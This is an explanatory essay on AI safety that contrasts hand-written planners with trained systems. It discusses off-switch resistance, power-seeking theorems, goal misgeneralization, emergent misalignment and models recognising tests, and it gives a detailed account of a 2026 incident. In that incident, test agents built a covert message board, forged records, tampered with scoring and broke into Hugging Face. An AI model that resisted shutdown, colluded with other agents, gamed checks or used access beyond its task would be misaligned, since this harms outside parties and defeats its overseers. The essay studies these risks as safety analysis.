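In another game, *Bubble Bobble*, the program paused for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising future, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suggests that pausing probably looked like modest progress because some bytes, such as the one that tracks the music, kept going up.

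Murphy's program derived its objective from recorded play, and it learned a little while playing by adjusting how often it tried certain button sequences according to how well they had worked. But neither kind of learning is needed to explain why it paused the game. A programmer could write an objective by hand that subtracts 100 points when the game ends, and include the pause button among the actions. A planner that found no other way to avoid losing would also pause the game.

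### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without careful design, because it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The core of his argument, as given in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play when it is off, so it should try to stay on.

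Suppose a robot's objective is the number of good games it plays this week. Its program predicts 20 if it stays on and 5 if someone turns it off on Tuesday. If blocking the switch means playing one fewer game, the plan that includes blocking scores 19 and the plan that doesn't scores 5.

The same reasoning applies to other things that help with many goals. More computing power would let the robot examine more moves, and money would buy more computing power. The robot would also have a reason to protect its objective. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions, for example a system with very little money, which might accept payment to promote a marketer's products if it would otherwise be shut down.

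Omohundro was writing about advanced systems that could improve themselves, but the argument about the off switch does not require self-improvement or learning. It requires an objective that the robot can satisfy only while running, a model that includes the switch, an action that affects the switch, and enough search to find a plan that connects them. Deep Blue had such an objective, but its model contained only chess positions and its only actions were chess moves, so it could not have considered a plan to keep someone from unplugging it.

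### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of this argument using a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and possibly chance. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

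To avoid assuming a particular goal, they took a reward function and reassigned its numbers to the states in every possible way. They say that "most" reward functions favour one result over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the first result as favour the second.

For example, a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or settle permanently in the kitchen, the hall or the study. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and a room does in the other 18. If only the long-run average reward counts, staying on is therefore optimal in three-quarters of the cases. With 999 rooms, it would be optimal in 99.9%.

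The main theorem generalizes this count by comparing two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent (the decision-maker) can reach. Suppose that swapping some states turns the second set into a copy of part of the first, and that the remaining outcomes that could be best for some reward function share no states with either set. Then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the first set rather than the second. So if there are at least three states where the agent could stay for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. An agent that has been shut down stays shut down, so it has to avoid shutdown to end up in another state.

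Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible goals. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. An agent that can choose where to stay among *n* states can expect

*n* / (*n* + 1)

which is 2/3 for two states and 9/10 for nine. In this sense, keeping options open gives an agent more power.

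The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Its policy is exactly optimal.
- For the result about shutdown, only the average reward over an unlimited future counts.
- Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally, although designers do not choose objectives by shuffling numbers.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks hide some information, that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex settings, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They expected their main conclusions to apply more widely but did not prove it.

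The theorem does not assume learning. It concerns optimal policies, however they are obtained, although the paper also discusses agents trained by trial and error. A hand-written program can calculate an optimal policy exactly for a small enough model, so the theorem fits such a planner better than it fits most trained systems, whose policies are only approximately optimal.

### Objections to the power-seeking argument

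In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a machine that has to deliver milk from a shop as soon as possible would only delay the delivery if it first gathered resources or improved itself.

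Gallow also asks what a perfectly rational machine would do if its desires were chosen at random. In a single decision, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The robot with three rooms, for example, is as likely to prefer being off to being in the kitchen as the reverse. The only reason it will probably not choose shutdown is that it would have to prefer being off to all three rooms.

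Gallow accepts that a machine with random desires is more likely to make choices that leave it more choices later. He also finds that such a machine tends to leave less to chance and, in many decisions, to preserve its current desires. But he denies that keeping more options open is the same as trying to survive. In his example, a machine can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Because playing can lead to many more choices, a machine with random desires is more likely to play. Gallow concludes that the general claim about convergence on survival, resources and similar means is "mostly false", and that what remains of it does not show that building a superintelligent machine would probably lead to catastrophe.

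Other philosophers are similarly cautious. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power helps with many goals, but thinks the idea may predict little because people cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

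Turner has also come to doubt how much such theorems reveal about trained systems. In his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that the reward used in training shapes a system's behaviour but does not necessarily become the goal the system pursues. A theorem about policies that maximize reward may therefore be a poor guide to what a trained system will do. This problem matters much less for a hand-written planner, because its code maximizes the written objective.

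Gallow's objection about random desires also affects planners less than it might seem to, because nobody chooses a planner's objective at random. A cleaning robot's objective rewards cleaning, which the robot can do only while it is on. His point about costs still applies, though. Let *p* be the probability that someone will switch the robot off, *V* the score it would then lose, and *c* the score it gives up by preventing this. A planner that maximizes its expected score will block the switch if

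*p* × *V* > *c*

Suppose the robot needs two minutes to clean a tile and one minute to block the switch, and being switched off would mean 50 fewer clean tiles. Then *c* is half a tile, and the robot blocks the switch if *p* is greater than 1%. The milk robot may have so little time left that blocking the switch is never worth the time.

Engineers who wrote the objective and the model can do this calculation before they switch the machine on. They can also subtract many points for interfering with the switch, or put the switch where none of the robot's actions can reach it. The penalty has the same weakness as the one for locking the door, because it covers only the kinds of interference the engineers described.

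### Narrow and broad models

A planner can find a harmful plan only if its model contains the objects and effects that the plan uses. Hand-written planners have mostly had narrow models. A route planner's model contains roads and travel times, so it can send lorries through a quiet village but cannot plan to bribe a traffic officer. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent plan some of its Deep Space 1 probe's activities. NASA's engineers had modelled the spacecraft's equipment and tasks, but not the people on Earth who might want to stop it.

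Writing a broad model by hand takes an enormous amount of work. The Cyc project has been trying since 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers can reason with. After decades and millions of entries, it still covered only part of what people know about everyday life. A cleaning robot would need a great deal of this knowledge to plan around its owner's habits, the household fuse box and the lock on the door.

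The main exception is a setting that consists of software, because programmers can use a copy of it as the model. Murphy did not have to describe the rules of Mario, since the emulator already contained them, including the mistakes. A more serious example is the computer security contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2016, in which machines found and repaired weaknesses in programs without human help. The winner, Mayhem, relied mainly on systematic search through what the programs could do. An attacker could use the same kind of search to find weaknesses to exploit.

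Outside such settings, learning is what has made broad models practical. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has absorbed information about off switches, locks, passwords and what people tend to do when a machine misbehaves, without engineers having to enter it by hand. The information is not always correct, but it covers far more of the world than the model in any hand-written planner. Engineers can freeze such a language model and connect it to an ordinary search program. Neither component would then learn anything in use, but the search could consider plans that involve the off switch and the people who might press it.

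## What learning adds to the risk

A search program connected to a language model gains a broad model of the world, but its makers know less about it than they would about a hand-written planner. Nobody wrote the trained part, so the makers cannot look up what it will do, when it will fail or what it will aim for. The best-documented case so far of what learning can add to the risk is from July 2026, when AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, although no person had told them to.

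### No script to read

An engineer who asks why software pushed down the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX can find the instruction responsible. A trained network has no such instruction, because its behaviour depends on how huge numbers of parameters work together. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Someone reading one a second would need about 5,500 years to finish, and would still not know how the model behaves.

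Researchers can work out some of what a model learned in training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its smaller models added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the sum, while another part worked out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. The researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

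Scripted programs can also be hard to understand, especially when they have millions of lines of code. But after a trained system misbehaves, investigators have to study its training as well as the system itself. According to The Decoder, the AI evaluation organisation METR wants these investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

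### Inputs unlike the training data

Testing can fail to reveal distribution shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike its training data. Developers usually test a model on examples they kept back from that data. Tan and colleagues point out that this assumes the model will meet the same mixture of cases in use, which is often false.

Suppose a pedestrian detector is right 99% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog. If 1% of the test images are foggy, its measured accuracy is

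0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 70% ≈ 98.7%

In a week when half the images are foggy, its accuracy falls to 84.5%, although nothing in the detector has changed.

A hand-written detector could do just as badly in fog, but people can more easily find the boundary between its safe and unsafe inputs. The routine that failed on the first Ariane 5 rocket worked for values up to 32,767 and failed above that, and anyone who read the code looking for such a limit could have found it. A neural network's boundaries are spread across its parameters and can be in unexpected places. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, mention attacks that fool an image-recognition network by changing a single pixel.

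Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering depends on deterministic behaviour, well-defined operating conditions and a person who can take over, and that AI systems undermine all three. They distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the technique. A busy street is hard to specify whether engineers write the rules or train a network, so only part of the danger of a driverless car is due to learning.

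### Goals that training did not intend

In specification gaming, the objective is wrong and the machine meets it. A system that learns can also acquire the wrong goal from a correct objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In a standard example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play the video game CoinRun. The program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end.

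"Reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the goal the researchers intended. They could find out which goal the program had learned only by testing it where the two required different behaviour. Hand-written planners avoid this problem because they pursue the objective written in their code.

Training a language model to do one harmful thing can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security weaknesses and did not mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or said that AI should enslave humanity, although the examples contained nothing about politics, people or AI. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected,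 and about 6% of the time on a wider set chosen in advance.

When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly hand over dangerous code. A scripted program would not change its replies about dictators because someone had edited its routine for opening files. The evidence comes mostly from the model's answers to questions, so it tells us little about how such a model would act with tools.

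In November 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar effect when they let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks like those the company uses to train its products. The model began to misbehave in other situations too, and in 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the wider misbehavior, though the model still cheated. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article, describes an Anthropic test in which a model rewarded for shortcuts went on to attack simulated computers outside its assignment to get the right answers.

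### Learning that continues after the test

Online learning adds the risk that a machine's behaviour will change after it has passed its test. A very simple example is an alarm that sounds when the pressure in a tank is more than 1 bar above normal. Each hour, after checking the pressure, the alarm moves its estimate of normal 1% of the way towards the latest reading.

If the pressure jumps by 2 bar, the alarm sounds, so it passes the test. If a fault raises the pressure by 0.009 bar an hour, the estimate follows. The gap between the two approaches

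0.009 ÷ 0.01 = 0.9 bar

and the alarm never sounds. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the pressure has risen by 9 bar. An alarm with a fixed threshold would have sounded after 112 hours.

People can also deliberately steer a system that learns while in use. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which was meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages.

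Most current language models are frozen between releases, but each new release raises a milder form of the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using signals that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version had done well in the company's standard tests, yet it flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. A frozen model can also behave differently as its short-term record fills with notes from earlier work or from other agents, which become part of its input. Testers who start with an empty record may never see that behaviour.

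### Systems that can recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because programmers had written a rule to detect the tests. A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many descriptions of tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92.

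A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that special training had cut the rate at which the model o3 took secret, forbidden actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was probably being tested, and it behaved better when it mentioned this. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

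Testing could become much less effective if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. A thousand tests would then reveal the misbehaviour once on average, instead of the ten times expected if the model recognised none of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack on it began with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI model receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in environments that were supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and told that other methods would not count. OpenAI had switched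 off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records, which included the reasoning the agents had written as they worked. The attack developed as follows:

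1. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's creators had not intended. One agent found that it could create folders in a shared store of software. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its own task was impossible and had noticed that other agents were using the same store, so it put a request for help in the name of a folder.
2. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way. About 1,200 eventually took part, and they posted over 70,000 messages and files.
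3. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags. Submitting them would have earned full marks, but the agents' reasoning assumed that another program would read their records and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such check.
4. To get around the imaginary check, agents divided up the work of forging their records, replacing the target programs and tampering with the scoring. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group.
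5. On 10 July, an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face that users had left exposed on the internet. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own test until 20 July.

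No person instructed the agents to set up the message board, forge records or enter Hugging Face's computers, though the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and that over 90% of the 533 agents established on the board at the time joined in anyway.

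The two reports do not fully agree on the purpose of the attack, even though the investigators had the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, since they could already calculate the flags. Wijk and colleagues also had to let GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of the material. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

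This was a loss of control, because for about a week nobody at OpenAI knew there was an attack to stop. The evidence that it was a loss of control in the strong sense is weaker. At least 96 of the agents successfully faked some of the actions in their records, but all the fakes investigators found were small trials. When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The attack on Hugging Face ended when the company cut off access.

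### How training contributed

OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software it could not see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full reward. Another had to give a post on a test website a certain time, but the website offered no way to set one, so the agent took over the computer that ran the website and changed the time there. It was also rewarded for finishing the task. These rewards made similar behaviour more likely in future. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed systems outside their task in a rising share of runs.

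The message board has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official communication tool. It believes some of them generalized this to communicating by any means available, and it found that notes between agents had begun to appear during training in May. In the July test, agents with separate tasks found each other through an unofficial channel, which OpenAI describes as outside the models' usual training. The test combined distribution shift with a habit that had worked in other circumstances.

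Impossible tasks made things worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed.

The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors noted that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. If success earns 1 point and failure 0, an agent that cannot solve its task gains from any attempt with a probability *p* above zero of going undetected. If getting caught cost *k* points, cheating would pay on average only when

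*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With a penalty of 9 points, an agent would need more than a 90% chance of escaping detection. Knox thought the missing penalty was probably one cause among several. The missing penalty would shape a model's habits only if training used similar scoring, because testing normally doesn't change the model's parameters.

An OpenAI model behaved similarly during a task that had nothing to do with hacking, so instructions to hack do not explain every case. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that during training in June, the model had to find out how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. It couldn't find the figure, so it gained access to a non-public part of a government statistics service and downloaded internal files and passwords. OpenAI apologised and said that the model had not reached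 patient records.

### A scripted program in the same place

Suppose OpenAI had instead run thousands of copies of an ordinary scripted tool that tries a list of known attacks.

| Situation | What the agents did | What the scripted tool would do |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Looked for other ways to get a passing mark | Reach the end of its list and report failure |
| Other copies leave traces in a shared store | Used the store to ask for help | Ignore them, unless a programmer had told it to read them |
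| The flags follow a formula | Worked out the formula | Use it only if a programmer had supplied it |
| A check might exist | Researched ways to deceive it | Nothing, because the tool has no information about checks |
| Exposed passwords are on the internet | Searched for them and used them | Use them only if a programmer had included such a search |
| Another copy finds a way in | Dropped other work to join the attack | Continue with its own list |

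Programmers could have written any one of these responses in advance. Stuxnet's programmers, for example, made the worm hide its activity from the operators of an Iranian uranium plant. But no ordinary script could have assembled all of the responses over a few days, in a situation that nobody at OpenAI had foreseen. A search program of the kind that won DARPA's 2016 contest could have found unknown flaws in the software store, but it would have had no basis for connecting them with a company that might hold information about the test.

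Other parts of the incident had little to do with learning. Many agents used the same shared password for the software store, and their heavy traffic had knocked it out on 4 July, which thousands of badly written scripts could also have done. A monitoring tool had sent an alert about earlier activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test as unnecessary, a lapse similar to the unread e-mails at Knight Capital. The agents turned these ordinary weaknesses into a break-in by persistently looking for them.

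### Grown or normal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". They say engineers understand the process that adjusts a model's parameters but not the mind-like thing it produces, much as a farmer can grow wheat without being able to design it. They expect such a system to end up with aims that only loosely resemble its training targets, and conclude that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction in pursuing those aims.

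Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without extraordinary measures. They recommend defences that engineers already use, such as limited access, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs, so that safety does not depend on a model having good aims. They also expect companies to discover that a system is unreliable while using it for minor tasks, before trusting it with important ones.

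The July incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares's account of where an AI's behaviour comes from. Nobody at OpenAI designed the message board or the division of labour, and the company had to search millions of records afterwards to find out how its training had encouraged them. But the agents' aims were less alien than the book's argument requires. They were trying to pass the test they had been given, and OpenAI's training had unintentionally rewarded them for getting marks by improper means. Developers can correct particular rewards once they find the problem, although OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. The incident provides no direct evidence about a superhuman system, since the agents misjudged how their test was scored and lost their access when people revoked it.

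The break-in also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, because the environment lacked several of the defences they list. OpenAI says the instructions and software surrounding its models in products can reduce attacks on outside systems in this test more than 100-fold. It also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in. Both are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight.

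Their expectation about early warnings was less accurate. The warnings came in May and June, as they would have predicted, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge.

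The lawsuit also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, in which an agent allegedly escaped its environment and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the monitoring worked but there was no automatic cut-off. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is meant to fix that kind of gap.

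On this evidence, learning fundamentally changes how dangerous behaviour arises, but not yet whether people can stop it. Familiar defences still work, though engineers have to design them for a system that may look for gaps in them. A fence around an ordinary factory robot only has to keep people out, because the robot does not try to leave. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

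Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She called the attack "a major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last. That prediction depends on whether future systems get better at avoiding detection faster than their developers get better at detecting them, which one incident cannot show.

### Where learning makes machines safer

The Moscow chess robot broke a boy's finger partly because it could not detect a hand. Engineers have never managed to write rules that reliably recognise hands, cyclists or a child behind a parked car. In 2012, a neural network entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct name for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which relied on features people had designed. Trained networks have improved greatly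 since then.

Learned systems can also recover from situations that nobody anticipated. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues used only simulation to train a four-legged robot to walk. The robot then crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which had been in the simulation. A scripted gait depends on its programmers to foresee how the ground might give way.

Driverless cars provide the most evidence about injuries. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined an earlier 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

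These figures come from Waymo or from work done with it, but the differences are too large for ordinary errors in the comparison to explain easily. The figures are less informative about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be involved in only one or two, on average, over the distance Waymo reported.

Waymo's results are not due to learning alone. Its cars also have laser scanners, detailed maps and hand-written limits, and they don't drink or fall asleep. The results also don't apply to every company. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a competitor, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

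Waymo's cars have weaknesses of their own. In autumn 2025, school officials in Austin, Texas, recorded the cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times, including some after Waymo changed the software to prevent this. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco that December, the cars crossed thousands of dark junctions correctly. But they often sent remote staff requests for confirmation first, and so many arrived at once that some cars stood still and blocked traffic.

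All these comparisons are with human drivers, because no scripted car drives itself through ordinary city traffic. The Docklands Light Railway in London can run without learning systems because barriers keep people off its tracks. Where engineers can close off the surroundings this way, a scripted machine may well be safer, since it cannot learn behaviour that its designers did not intend. On an open street, a car that followed only hand-written rules would fail to recognise many of the people it had to avoid.

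Learned systems can also help investigate attacks by other learned systems. SMARTmania reports that Hugging Face used an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open Chinese model on its own computers.

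## How far each kind of machine can be shown to be safe

Engineers can support the claim that a machine is safe by testing it, proving properties of its program, or building barriers that limit the damage whatever the program does. Testing has the same mathematical limit for scripted and learned machines. Proof can establish much more about scripted ones, and barriers are easier to trust around a machine that does not search for gaps in them.

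### What failure-free hours show

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* times an hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). A high failure rate would make a long run without failures unlikely, so testers usually rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

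e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* hours of testing without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The table gives the number of failure-free hours needed to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below a particular target.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
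|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The target in the last row is typical for software that could crash an airliner. In 1993, Butler and Finelli made the same point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure.

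The calculation does not depend on whether people wrote the machine's rules or training produced them, so a scripted autopilot and a neural network need the same number of hours.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the test resembles real use. A Patriot battery restarted every eight hours could have run for 10,000 hours without a clock error making it miss a Scud. From that record, testers would estimate a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 per hour, yet the same battery would lose its targets after about 20 hours without a restart. Butler and Finelli point out that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even longer.

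Any change to a machine's rules also weakens the evidence gathered before the change. With a scripted program, engineers can sometimes show that a correction affects only one routine, and so keep the evidence about the rest. Retraining a network can change any part of its behaviour, as happened when training on insecure code changed what a model said about dictators.

The same calculation applies to driverless cars. A company's cars would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show, from deaths alone, that they are safer than American drivers. That is nearly twice the distance Waymo had reported by September 2025.

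### Attempts to shorten the test

Testers can correct each fault they find and extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first correction and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

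Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on about one input in two million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who write the same program tend to find the same parts difficult. Voting may still make a system safer, but nobody can justify estimating the system's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its versions.

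Testing is far more practical for a system that rarely has to do anything. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check it in 16 days. Flight controls need about ten decisions a second, so their testing can't be shortened this way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that people can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

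Engineers can also look inside the machine while they test it. For a written program, they can check that their tests have run every instruction, which shows any parts they have missed. Researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks by counting how many units the tests activate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, doubt that this works, because a unit in a network doesn't have a clear meaning the way a variable in a program does. Activating every unit may therefore have little to do with whether the network is safe.

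A more important difference is that a short written program may contain no faults, and engineers can sometimes give good reasons to think so. People find failures in trained networks doing real tasks so easily that nobody can plausibly claim such a network is perfect.

### A proof about a lift door

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Consider a lift whose program has three states:

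- Open: the door is unlocked and the motor is off.
- Closed: the door is locked and the motor is off.
- Moving: the door is locked and the motor is on.

The lift starts in Open, and its program has four rules:

1. In Open, if the sensor reports that the door has locked, switch to Closed.
2. In Closed, if someone presses the door button, unlock the door and switch to Open.
3. In Closed, if someone calls the lift from another floor, start the motor and switch to Moving.
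4. In Moving, when the lift reaches the floor, stop the motor and switch to Closed.

The specification is that the motor never runs while the door is unlocked. The proof also needs a model of the equipment, in this case that the sensor is accurate, the motor responds correctly to commands, and the door stays locked until the program unlocks it.

The proof is to check that each rule leaves the lift as the new state describes it. Rule 1 applies only once the door has locked, and it leaves the motor off. Rule 2 unlocks the door while the motor is off. Rule 3 starts the motor while the door is locked, and rule 4 stops the motor without changing the lock. The descriptions are true at the start, so they remain true after every step. The motor runs only in the Moving state, where the door is locked.

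These four checks cover every sequence of button presses, however long, which exhaustive testing could never do. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the program is simple enough to check. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only for systems whose designers planned for it.

The proof fails if the model is wrong, for example if a passenger forces the door. The specification can also be wrong. A lift that never moves would satisfy this one, so engineers would have to add a requirement that a lift eventually answers every call. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that conventional verification can show that a program meets its specification, but offers limited help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant.

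### Line 14 and seL4

Paris opened its driverless Metro line 14 in October 1998. The engineers at Matra Transport wrote its safety-critical software with the B method, which starts from a specification and adds detail in stages. At each stage they proved that the more detailed version still met the earlier one. They wrote about 110,000 lines in the B language, proved nearly 28,000 small theorems and generated 86,000 lines of program code. Engineers reported in 2007 that nobody had found a fault in that code in the tests that followed the proofs or in nearly nine years of service.

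seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. In 2009, researchers in Australia announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of code did what its specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years of work and ran to 200,000 lines, and the researchers found well over 100 faults along the way. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates the code into machine instructions) and a few hundred lines written directly for the processor were correct.

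These results come from the people who built the systems, but outsiders have tested a verified compiler called CompCert. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported using randomly generated programs to find more than 325 faults in widely used compilers. They found no wrong translations in the parts of CompCert that its makers had proved correct, after about six years of processor time.

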